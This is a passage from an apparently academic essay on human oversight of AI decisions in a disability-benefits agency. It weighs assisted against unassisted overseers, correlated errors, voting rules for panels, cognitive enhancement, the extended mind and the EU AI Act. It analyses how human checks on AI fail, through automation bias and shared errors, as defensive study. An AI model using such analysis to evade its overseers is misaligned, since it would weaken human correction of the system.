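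On the divided panel, the two unassisted overseers can say which sentence of the medical report they think the system misread. If the other three can only report that their assistant rated the refusal as sound, giving them extra weight would shift power towards people who cannot explain how they use it. But the argument doesn't always favour the unassisted. An assistant that put the medical report into plain language could help the applicant understand her case, and an official who works alone may refuse a claim on a hunch. Danaher admits that human experts may know more than they can explain. He also accepts that algorithms can bring better results and perhaps less biased decisions, so the loss of understanding should be weighed against those gains. He considers several remedies, including human review and cognitive enhancement, and doubts that any would be enough alone.

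Opacity may affect legitimacy less directly than Danaher supposes. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For instance, an official who cannot explain why a claim failed may breach a duty to give reasons and leave the applicant with no reasons to challenge on appeal. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments.

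His reply has less effect where people still hold the posts, because the duties remain theirs, but it changes what the agency should ask of them. If the three assisted overseers can give the applicant full reasons that she can check against her file, she has little reason to complain that nobody can trace the assistant's inner workings. If they can't, Danaher's objection still applies. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues for demanding such justifications for each system, even where the law already regulates automated decisions. Legislators cannot foresee how each system will develop, and having to account for a system forces the decision-maker to spell out its goals. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski, who also starts from Danaher's argument, holds that governments still have good reasons to use algorithms in areas such as welfare.

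### When augmentation follows wealth

If augmentation costs money, some people will get it before others, and giving augmented people more say in oversight will partly mean giving more say to the wealthy. Estlund raises a version of this problem, known as the demographic objection, against rule by the educated. Education may well improve people's political judgment, but educated people also differ from the rest of the population in other ways, and a reasonable person could suspect that those differences cancel out the advantage. Even if that suspicion is wrong, it is enough to block the justification for giving the educated more power, as long as it is a qualified view.

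In 2021, the political theorists Sean Ingham and David Wiens generalized the point, arguing that whatever leads people to acquire knowledge may also give them traits that make their decisions worse. Well-informed voters, for example, tend to be strong partisans, who tend to process evidence in a biased way. The moral form of the objection is that concentrating power in already advantaged groups is unjust whatever the results.

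Oversight could run into both forms. The agency might let its overseers use AI assistants but make them pay for their own. Those who subscribe might be richer and less likely to have lived with someone who depends on disability support. Their assistants could make them better at reading medical reports, while their circumstances could make them worse at judging whether an applicant could get through a working day. Giving them extra votes would amplify both effects. Estlund remarks that it is easier to see a threat to justice when power follows wealth than when it follows some plausible marker of competence. That distinction would be hard to draw if overseers had to buy their assistants, because they would be buying the marker of competence.

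The first form of the objection also applies to democracy, which is a problem for defenders of an equal say. Less informed voters have biases of their own, and large, diverse electorates can also be ignorant or polarized. Someone living under a working epistocracy could use the same reasoning to resist a move to universal suffrage. Ingham and Wiens accept that their argument gives no reason to favour universal suffrage. The objection therefore supports caution about any untested transfer of power, whichever group would gain. In the agency, the two overseers who decline assistance might share a distrust of technology that makes them too quick to find fault with the system. Only a record of how both groups have done on similar files could show which bias matters more. This reply does not answer the moral form of the objection, although a large enough improvement in decisions might still outweigh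 it.

Enhancement may not widen inequality at all. Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, replies in three ways to people who would ban it on that ground:

- He finds no empirical evidence that it must widen gaps. Modafinil seems to do less for people who already perform well, so wide access could bring people closer together.
- The benefits might outweigh the harm of greater inequality. A single enhanced scientist who found a cure would help many people who had never taken the drug.
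- A ban could make matters worse by creating a black market with higher prices, whereas subsidies could give poor families access.

The first reply has the weakest support. A lack of evidence that gaps will widen doesn't show that they won't, and the modafinil example assumes that everyone can get the drug. The third is more useful to an agency, which can give the same assistant to all its overseers. That would remove the price barrier, but some overseers would still decline to use it.

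Bognar imagines a liberal state where many people refuse freely available enhancements. He thinks equal political rights could survive there, since many countries already have large gaps in health without similar gaps in civil and political rights. But people who refused could not compete on equal terms for demanding or prestigious jobs, so equality of opportunity would be lost.

Some egalitarians care mainly about whether citizens relate as equals, and they would expect these differences to become lasting differences in political power. To prevent that, the state would have to restrict enhancement, which would favour one view of the good life over others. Bognar finds no solution to this conflict that a liberal state could justify to all its citizens. He also notes that the enhanced would not necessarily dominate, since politicians could win power by exploiting unenhanced people's distrust.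 Applied to AI oversight, his scenario would mean that everyone kept an equal vote on the rules for AI while the enhanced took most of the jobs checking it.

### Whether refusing may cost a person their say

People may refuse augmentation because they think it wrong to alter human nature, or because they fear the side effects of a drug or the risks of surgery. An overseer might reject an AI assistant because it could record everything she reads and asks, or would send applicants' medical files to an outside company.

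The case for a right to refuse is strongest for citizens. Competent adults may turn down medical treatment for reasons their doctors find foolish. If a state took away the vote of everyone who refused an enhancement, it would heavily penalize a choice it claimed to leave free. The people who objected most strongly to the rule would also be unable to vote to repeal it.

An official who refuses enhancement has a weaker claim to her post, because it gives her power over other people. If she makes more mistakes without enhancement, her principled refusal harms the applicants whose cases she decides. Similarly, a pacifist may refuse to carry a weapon but has no right to command a regiment. Bognar argues that people who turn down beneficial enhancements are responsible for the resulting disadvantages, so the state owes them no compensation.

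That reply treats every refusal as a free choice, but some are not. Many egalitarians think people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their circumstances. An overseer whose heart condition rules out a stimulant hasn't chosen to refuse it, so her employer should look for another way to help her before it moves her. Another overseer may refuse to use the assistant in order to protect applicants' privacy. She is acting on a duty to the people she serves, so the agency should make the assistant secure before it holds her refusal against her.

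An agency that wants to remove an overseer for refusing cognitive enhancement should have to show both that without it she falls below the standard the job requires and that replacing her would bring a substantial improvement. Estlund's comparison with paternalism is useful here, although he applies it to voters. If she meets the standard, removing her because assisted colleagues do better comes close to punishing her for refusing. If she falls below it, the agency may give her other work, but she keeps her vote and her right to challenge its decisions. The agency has more reason to protect a refusal to take a drug than a refusal to open a program, since the drug acts on her body and she can close the program at any time.

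### Facts, values and preferences

Evidence about accuracy is most relevant to questions of fact, such as whether a medical report indicates that an applicant can climb stairs. Panels also face questions of value, such as whether to forgive a late form from someone who was in hospital. If assisted overseers read medical reports better, the agency has a reason to give their reading more weight, but that doesn't show that they know better how forgiving the agency should be.

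In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe human preferences as an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. They add that human values keep evolving, so an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. They also say researchers may have no good way to get reference answers to moral questions. Without such answers, an agency couldn't test whether assisted overseers judge these questions better.

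They rank people above AI, but they don't rank unassisted people above assisted ones. Each person is an authority on her own preferences, which supports giving both groups an equal voice when an agency asks what the public wants. But an overseer is not an authority on what applicants want, and an accurately reported preference can still be unjust, such as a majority's wish to refuse support to foreigners. Estlund defends equal power over such questions because people cannot agree on who the experts are, not because everyone is equally right.

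This suggests that citizens should set the standards on equal terms, and that the agency should choose overseers for their skill in applying them. But many decisions involve both setting and applying standards. Whether an applicant is fit for work depends partly on what her joints can do and partly on how much pain society may expect a worker to bear. An overseer who is an expert on joints could decide how much pain is acceptable without noticing that this is a separate question.

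Assistance might also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. An overseer may become more forgiving after her assistant tells her that half of all late forms come from people in hospital, and most people would call that learning. She may instead become stricter because the assistant describes every late applicant as uncooperative. In both cases the new preference is hers, so her report of it is accurate by definition, but accuracy in this sense doesn't show whether the assistant informed her or steered her.

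Jain and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an assistant when it displayed its verdicts and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. They did not test whether assistance shifts people's preferences. Such a shift would be harder to detect than a factual error because there are no correct answers to check preferences against. An agency could look for one by randomly assigning overseers to assistants that frame the same facts differently and checking whether the overseers' standards diverge. Equal votes would offer little protection against such a shift if most voters had formed their views with the same assistant.

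## The case for keeping some overseers unassisted

An agency could protect its panel against a shared assistant's mistakes by requiring that some members never consult it. People who favour this rule can accept that assisted overseers get more files right and still want some panel members who make different mistakes.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a second reader helps only to the extent that it fails differently from the first. They are writing about hospitals, which often adopt an AI system as a second reader on the assumption that another check can only reduce error. Two AI systems might each be right 90% of the time, but one may fail on the same cases the doctors miss, while the other catches them. The same reasoning applies when people check the AI. An overseer who is right less often than her colleague may still be the better check if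 she tends to be right where the system is wrong.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Let e be how often the AI errs, m how often an overseer passes an error, and f how often she overturns a correct output. If every output is a yes or a no, so that overturning a wrong one makes it right, the final error rate is:

final error = e·m + (1 − e)·f

The term e·m covers the AI's errors that get past the overseer, and (1 − e)·f covers the errors she introduces. An overseer who approves everything has an m of 1 and an f of 0, which leaves the error rate at e.

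Suppose the agency's system is wrong in 10% of cases, and compare two invented overseers.

| Overseer | Errors passed (m) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 8.8% |
| Unassisted | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 17.5% |

The assisted overseer lowers the system's 10% error rate, while her unassisted colleague raises it. But the assisted overseer lets through 70 of every 100 errors the system makes, while the unassisted one lets through 40.

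The better choice for the agency depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In 1,000 cases, replacing the assisted overseer with the unassisted one would stop 30 more errors but overturn 117 more correct outputs. The unassisted overseer is therefore preferable if a missed error is more than 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm (117 divided by 30). If the panel reviews only refusals, a missed error leaves a disabled person without support, and a false alarm means paying someone who doesn't qualify. Many people would consider the missed error more than 3.9 times as bad, though a finance ministry might not.

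The required ratio rises as the AI improves. With the same values of m and f, a missed error would have to be 8.2 times as harmful as a false alarm if the system erred in 5% of cases, and about 43 times as harmful if it erred in 1%. An overseer who raises many false alarms is therefore hard to justify for a very reliable system, unless the system's rare errors are disastrous.

Telling the assisted overseer to be more suspicious would give the agency the same benefit only if she knew which outputs to suspect. If she objected at random to some of the outputs she now passes, she would have to overturn 44% of correct outputs to bring m down to 0.4. The unassisted overseer reaches the same m while overturning 15%. The case for keeping the unassisted overseer therefore depends on her noticing errors that the assisted overseer could not find even by being more cautious.

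Experimental data show a similar trade-off. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, some of which asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from an AI, or answered questions that an AI had split into parts, with suggested answers for the parts where it was confident. For each item, the researchers used the most common answer among three people.

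Overall accuracy was similar: 62.5% for people working alone, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with split questions. On items the AI model got wrong, people working alone were right about 36% of the time, compared with about 21% for people with either kind of assistance. On items the model got right, the assisted groups scored 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points higher than people working alone. People working alone also recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the assisted groups.

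These comparisons show that assistance can raise overall accuracy, as the split questions did, while people correct fewer of the AI's errors. They don't prove that assistance caused the whole difference, because Shi and colleagues did not design them to isolate its effect. The figures also don't measure m exactly, since a person can give a wrong answer that differs from the model's.

### Correlated errors

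Two judges have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. An organisation can measure this by comparing how often both are wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital tests its doctors and an AI on 1,000 cases. The doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital cannot count on each to catch the other's mistakes.

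Two judges can make the same error because one copies the other, or because something misleads each separately. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) shows that a record of their public answers may not reveal which happened. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to record what each judge thought at first and when each saw the other's view. The difference matters because taking away an overseer's assistant prevents her from copying it but does not protect her from a badly scanned medical report that would mislead anyone.

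### How many objections should stop a decision

The agency's panel of three assisted and two unassisted overseers had no rule for how many objections would stop a refusal. Suppose any single objection sends the case to review, and each member has the same m and f as in the table above.

If the three assisted overseers always err together, they catch no more errors than one of them would, and 70% of the system's errors pass all three. If the two unassisted overseers err independently of everyone else, the share of errors that pass all five is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 11.2%. But the panel also holds up about 29% of correct outputs, because only 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 71%, draw no objection.

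The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off in the 1980s, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. An organisation that requires everyone to approve a proposal stops more bad proposals but also more good ones. The agency could soften the rule by requiring more objections to block a proposal.

| Objections needed for a review | Errors that pass the panel | Correct outputs held up |
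|---|---|---|
| One | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| Two | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| Three, a majority | 70% | 2% |

Under majority rule, the two unassisted overseers have equal votes but no effect on which outputs are approved, because the other three always vote together. An agency that wants to benefit from unassisted overseers has to give a minority the power to send a case to review.

An oversight panel may not need many unassisted overseers. In 1,000 cases with 100 errors, the assisted overseers catch 30. If one objection is enough to trigger a review, the first unassisted overseer added catches 42 more errors and causes about 130 needless reviews. The second catches only another 17 and causes over 110 more needless reviews.

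The agency could also try to make the assisted overseers less alike. If all three erred independently, 5.5% of errors would pass the full panel, half as many as when they err together. Giving each a different assistant would achieve this only if the assistants made different mistakes, but models from different companies make many of the same ones.

A needless review does less harm than a wrong decision, because the reviewer can still let the correct output stand. But the reviewer must not rely on the same assistant, or the review may repeat the original mistake. When a doctor and an AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second doctor, because they argue that deferring to either party would erode the independence the hospital is paying for.

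### How independent unassisted people really are

The 11.2% figure is probably too optimistic, because some files are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 separately written versions of a computer program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

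Suppose half of the system's errors in the panel example are easy to spot and half are hard. Each unassisted overseer misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, while the three assisted overseers, still voting together, miss 50% and 90%. Each overseer's average miss rate is the same as before, but 22.3% of errors now get past all five, about twice the earlier figure.

Evidence from real decisions also supports this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It compared showing people the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Deciding separately was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice.

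The gain came mostly from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The second person had not copied the AI, so both presumably found the same cases difficult. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, although single people without advice did about 5 points better than people who received it. An agency that cares most about missed errors therefore has a reason to investigate the file when someone objects. If it only asks another person to vote, it may overrule a correct objection more than half the time.

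Language models may also have learned people's mistakes from what people wrote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models with the users of a forecasting website. On questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, the users' errors already varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. The comparison covers only five subject areas, and the similarity could be a coincidence. If it is real, overseers who have never used a chatbot can still share its biases.

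Still, people's mistakes only partly overlap with an AI's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of unassisted people and those of a model, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested whether people and models could recognise synthetic legal evidence, reported correlations from 0.26 to 0.34. In both studies, models' errors matched each other more closely than they matched people's.

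An agency would struggle to prove that its own overseers are independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if it and the doctors are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, which is more cases with known answers than most agencies have.

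An overseer who works without an assistant is still exposed to the system, since she usually sees the recommendation she is checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on items where confidence was low, people who saw a model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. One condition that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets for effective human review is that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

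### When an assistant becomes part of the overseer

An agency that reserves seats for unassisted overseers has to decide which aids count as assistance. Nobody would disqualify an overseer for taking notes. One explanation, from the theory of the extended mind, is that her notes are part of her own thinking.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, rely on what philosophers call the parity principle. A process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head. Tetris players, for example, can turn a falling block in their minds or press a button to turn it on the screen, which is faster. If a brain implant turned the block as quickly as the button does, we would count that as thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

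Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. It also contains only what he has already consciously accepted, but they leave open whether this fourth feature is necessary.

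A useful distinction when choosing overseers is between aids that record judgments the overseer has already made, such as a checklist she wrote after years of handling claims, and aids that do not, such as an AI's assessment of a file that reached her this morning.

Even if an assistant became part of an overseer's mind, she would still not be independent of its mistakes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a double of Otto who has mistakenly written down 51st Street as the museum's address, and they say he believes the museum is there. Likewise, an assistant's misreading of a medical report would become the overseer's own false belief.

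### When the overseer becomes part of the system

The influence can also run the other way. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) points out that we usually call an extended process someone's own thinking only if that person keeps some control or authorship. Unlike a notebook, which has no purposes and produces nothing new, generative AI contributes material of its own. The paper compares it to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

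Shi and colleagues split questions into parts, intending to leave people the ones the AI was unsure about. On a set of questions about different cultures, however, the AI filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. In practice, people did less of the writing and mostly reviewed answers the AI had already written.

In the formula, as an overseer's m approaches 1 and her f approaches 0, removing her makes less and less difference to the results, until she is a step in the system's process, whatever her job title. The agency could test for this using the same old files with known outcomes that it could already use to test competence.

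Some assistants would leave more of the judgment to her. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for a "Socratic" moral adviser that prompts users to work out sounder opinions for themselves. A similar assistant could ask an overseer which sentence of the medical report supports the refusal. She would still be assisted, and the choice of questions could steer her, but she would work out the answer herself.

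### Whether it matters that an aid is inside the head

The agency could avoid these difficulties by drawing its line at the skull, so that drugs and implants were allowed but software was not. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, rejects the idea that changing the brain is especially problematic just because the change is internal. He has two versions of an ethical parity principle:

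- The strong version assumes that the mind really does extend into tools. It holds that changing the tools people think with is ethically equivalent to changing their brains, other things being equal.
- The weak version assumes only that thinking depends heavily on its surroundings. It holds that our reasons for objecting to a change in the brain count equally against a change outside it, as far as those reasons apply there.

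DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, reject the strong version of the principle and substantially revise the weak one. But even the weak version suggests that an agency should ask how an aid affects an overseer's judgment before asking where the aid is.

In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher accepts the weak version but still expects an enhancement's location to matter in practice. Among technologies that improve moral judgment, he compares those that act directly on the brain with apps and algorithms that recommend what to do. A drug that made legislators more empathetic could change what they notice in a debate and become part of how they understand it. An app that told them how to vote might produce equally good votes while bypassing their reasoning. He adds that even an internal enhancement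 that worked unconsciously would still need the person's own brain, whereas external systems tend to become more automated until the person no longer takes part in the decision.

Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel make nearly the opposite claim. They argue that direct interventions in the brain bypass people's psychological capacities and leave them with less control over the resulting states. Levy replied in a seminar that only the effect on the person matters, not the means.

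Danaher's argument rests on an empirical prediction about where technology is heading, and he allows for exceptions. A book of moral philosophy, for example, is external, but it engages readers' reasoning by giving them arguments. He accepts that a digital assistant could do the same but doubts that most will, since much of their appeal is that they save people the effort of thinking. An external tool that finds the relevant page of a medical report may therefore leave more of the reasoning to an overseer than one that gives a verdict.

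### An implant that runs a company's AI

An implant could affect a person's thinking from within, as a drug does, while introducing the errors of an AI assistant. For example, a panel member's implant might run a technology company's model and draw her attention to whatever the model rates as important. She would experience its output as a hunch, and because she opens no program, her colleagues would think of her as unassisted.

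This is an internal enhancement by Danaher's definition, because it acts directly on her brain. It may not bypass her reasoning, because she still thinks about whatever catches her attention. But the close integration he values makes her a worse check on the system. She cannot read the file before seeing the advice, and she may be unable to tell the advice from her own thoughts. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel in which a character connected to a computer network wonders "what is system and what is Zhang".

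Danaher thinks that internal enhancement is preferable only if control stays with the person or close to her, a condition this implant would probably fail. He considers an imaginary "God Machine", devised by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, which monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a serious wrong. The machine works inside people's heads, but a distant computer controls it. A company that could update the implant's model overnight would have much of the control, and could change the judgment of every overseer who used its product at the same time.

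Being able to switch the implant off would give an overseer back some control, but her errors would still follow the model's whenever it was on. A memory-enhancing drug doesn't tie her errors to a model's, so when reserving seats, the agency should count overseers who take one as unassisted and those with the implant as assisted.

The agency could test that classification by giving her files with planted errors, first with the implant on and then with it off. If she misses the same errors as the model only when the implant is on, the implant is working as an assistant. If nobody can turn it off, the agency cannot make the comparison and has no good reason to treat her objections or her silence as independent evidence.

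## The case for shared assistance and institutional safeguards

Much of the trouble on the panel comes from how the agency set it up. The agency bought an assistant that runs on the same model as the system under review, left each overseer to decide whether to use it, and never decided what would happen when an overseer objected. People who favour shared assistance and institutional safeguards think the legitimacy of oversight depends more on choices like these than on any ranking of augmented and unaugmented judges. If every overseer could use a good assistant whose mistakes differed from the system's, and a reasoned objection always led to a careful review, the applicant would have less reason to care which officials had used one.

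The remedies that Danaher considers for rule by algorithm are of this kind.

### Human review and the experts behind it

One remedy is a right to have a person review an algorithm's decision. A 1995 European directive gave people a version of this right, and the scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed a fuller one. Under their scheme, people would learn that an algorithm had singled them out, see the evidence and logic used against them, and could appeal to an impartial body such as a court.

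Danaher doubts that reviewers could always follow the algorithm. A law could permit only systems that people can interpret, but this might sacrifice some of the benefits, and the companies and agencies that gain from opaque systems would resist it. Few citizens could examine even an interpretable system alone. They and the courts would need specialists to explain it and would seldom feel confident enough to challenge the explanation, so human review would replace rule by algorithm with rule by an expert elite.

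Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts in most public decisions, but he thinks societies should escape this dependence where they can. His worry applies more to the design of a system than to its result in a single case. An applicant may need a statistician to explain why a model gives weight to a certain phrase, but she can point out without one that the refusal says she can climb stairs when her medical report says she cannot. A review that starts from her file leaves her less dependent on experts than one that starts from the model.

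### Enhancement for everyone

If the gap between experts and everyone else is the problem, a society could try to narrow it. In an earlier paper, *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, Danaher (2013) defended biomedical interventions intended to improve the capacities people use to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. Laura Klaming and Anton Vedder had suggested that magnetic stimulation of the brain might one day improve the memory of eyewitnesses in court. Danaher extended their idea to voters, jurors, judges and litigants.

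Part of Danaher's case rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority is more likely than a single voter to answer a yes-or-no question correctly if the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Danaher suggests that enhancement could make voters more accurate and more independent, because they would be less open to emotional appeals and less inclined to rely on other people's views.

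The second half of that suggestion does not apply to AI assistance, because giving everyone the same assistant can make a panel less accurate even if it makes each member more accurate. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will reach a correct majority about 84% of the time. If a drug raised each of them to 80% and left them independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if all five reached 80% by following the same assistant, and so always agreed, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, less often than before they had the assistant. Real overseers don't follow an assistant so completely, so the loss might be small or absent.

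Danaher also argues that enhancement would help people understand the decisions that govern them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Dean Machin, in which a government closes private schools and sends children to the nearest public school. The government's reasons are set out in technical reports and costings that many parents cannot follow. Parents with better memories and fewer biases could understand more of this material.

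Judges in some countries must decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and Danaher thinks cognitive enhancement could help them learn to do this. But he warns that enhancing judges without enhancing jurors, lawyers and litigants might only strengthen the rule of experts. An agency could also have this problem if it enhanced its overseers and left applicants no better able to follow their reasoning.

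Danaher responds to the worry that people would face pressure to enhance themselves by arguing that enhancement would be an offer, not a threat. He adopts a definition on which coercion means credibly threatening to make someone worse off than she already is unless she does something she would not otherwise have done. He adds that states already compel children to go to school. His reply works better for citizens than for employees. An agency that threatened to dismiss an overseer for refusing a drug would be coercing her by Danaher's definition, because losing her post would leave her worse off than before.

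By the time he wrote about algocracy, Danaher had concluded that his proposal would not solve that problem. He distinguishes modest enhancement, which takes people up to or slightly past the best human performance so far, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Modest enhancement might bring citizens up to the level of experts, but it would not help either group understand a system that sorts billions of pieces of data in ways no human mind could follow.

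Danaher sees more promise in combining legal limits with enhancement. The law could restrict public bodies to systems that the most able people can understand, and enhancement could then bring everyone else up to that level. For this to work, the enhancements would have to exist, reach people who are not rich, and come with a large public education programme, since better memory alone does not teach people how a benefits system works.

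### An AI partner for every citizen

Some technologists would instead let citizens turn recording devices on the authorities. Danaher replies that collecting data does not help people who cannot interpret it. He therefore considers giving each person an AI partner that could explain the algorithms affecting their life. Such partners were mostly a prediction when he wrote. Today someone whose application is refused can show the letter to a chatbot and ask what it means and how to appeal.

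He raises two objections about who would control such partners. Organisations with large stores of data would benefit more than individuals, and most people would depend on others to build their partner, which would recreate the expert elite. The second objection has become more concrete now that a few companies make the leading models. If the applicant's chatbot ran on the same model as the agency's system, it might misread her medical report in the same way and tell her the refusal was sound.

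Danaher's other objection comes from chess. In the mid-2010s, he reported that teams of humans and computers were playing the best chess in the world, ahead of computers alone. But a top player could weaken a team by second-guessing the computer too often, and the best teams were not those whose human members understood chess best. Danaher feared that people with AI partners would likewise succeed by deferring to the AI, and would end up receiving decisions without helping to make them.

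The human-computer team has since lost its lead over chess engines alone, which now play so well that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, almost all games end in draws. This decline in the human's contribution strengthens Danaher's fear about deference, and we can no longer take comfort in the human making the team stronger.

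Chess is an imperfect guide to oversight, though. Both players see the whole board and the rules determine who has won, while an overseer may have information the system never received, such as what an applicant said in an interview. But chess does show that a human contribution can stop being useful. An agency that justifies human oversight by claiming that people and AI together do better than AI alone should test that claim again whenever it changes models.

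Defenders of the extended mind thesis might say that a partner's understanding becomes the user's own. Danaher answers that people need conscious understanding to take part in public decisions, and that someone who multiplies on a calculator is not conscious of the steps.

He also imagines people merging with their partners by replacing parts of the brain with devices or copying their minds into computers. This is speculative, and it might leave people as puzzled by public algorithms as before unless they also linked their minds to the systems that govern them. Everyone would have to do so, and it is unclear whether people would then remain separate individuals, as the demand that each person take part in decisions assumes.

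### What the EU AI Act requires

The law has so far relied mainly on human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated output. The article also covers interpreting an output, overriding it and stopping the system.

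Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. An agency cannot avoid these rules by pointing out that officials make the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that, under the European Commission's guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

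Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, even though the bias arises in the deployer's offices, where workload, tiredness and training affect it. They argue that deployers should share the duty, and that providers should not be able to meet it with just a warning in the manual.

The duty will be hard to enforce. One bad decision seldom proves that an overseer relied too much on a system, so a court would probably need experts to look for signs such as implausibly quick approvals. The parties may also disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If ten women and ten men apply and the system selects three women and four men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the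 promise, but an employer might still judge the process fair.

Overseers will not have the benefit of Article 14 for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, left the article's wording alone but postponed it:

- For uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, it applies from 2 December 2027.
- For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit some requirements, including those on oversight, where product law already gives equal protection.
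- Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

None of these provisions covers overseers who differ in their abilities or tools. Article 14 describes a person overseeing an AI system and does not mention a second system advising that person, so the text does not settle whether overseers should use an assistant. The agency might argue that an assistant is part of the "necessary support" it owes its overseers. The two who decline it might reply that they are guarding against the bias named in the Act.

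The Act's closest equivalent to a rule for panels applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, border and asylum work. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the Act doesn't specify a number of people anywhere else. However, nothing prevents the two people from consulting the same assistant.

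If the assistant evaluates claims for benefits, it might itself count as high-risk and need human oversight. But providers can exempt a listed system if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a judgment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people may over-rely on such systems anyway. If the assistant's provider claimed this exemption, the duty concerning automation bias would not cover the assistant.

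### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

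In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign off each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's later decision depends decisively on it, even when a person at the lender has full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They add that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person really made the decision.

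Article 22 is no more specific than the AI Act about assisted overseers, but the reasoning in SCHUFA could affect them. If the three assisted members outvoted their colleagues because their assistant endorsed the refusal, the applicant could argue that a model had decided her case twice and that people had merely passed the result along. A court might not extend a ruling about lenders to this situation, and national law might authorise the agency's procedure anyway. The GDPR may also change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments have agreed a position for negotiations on amending it.

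### Institutions around the overseer

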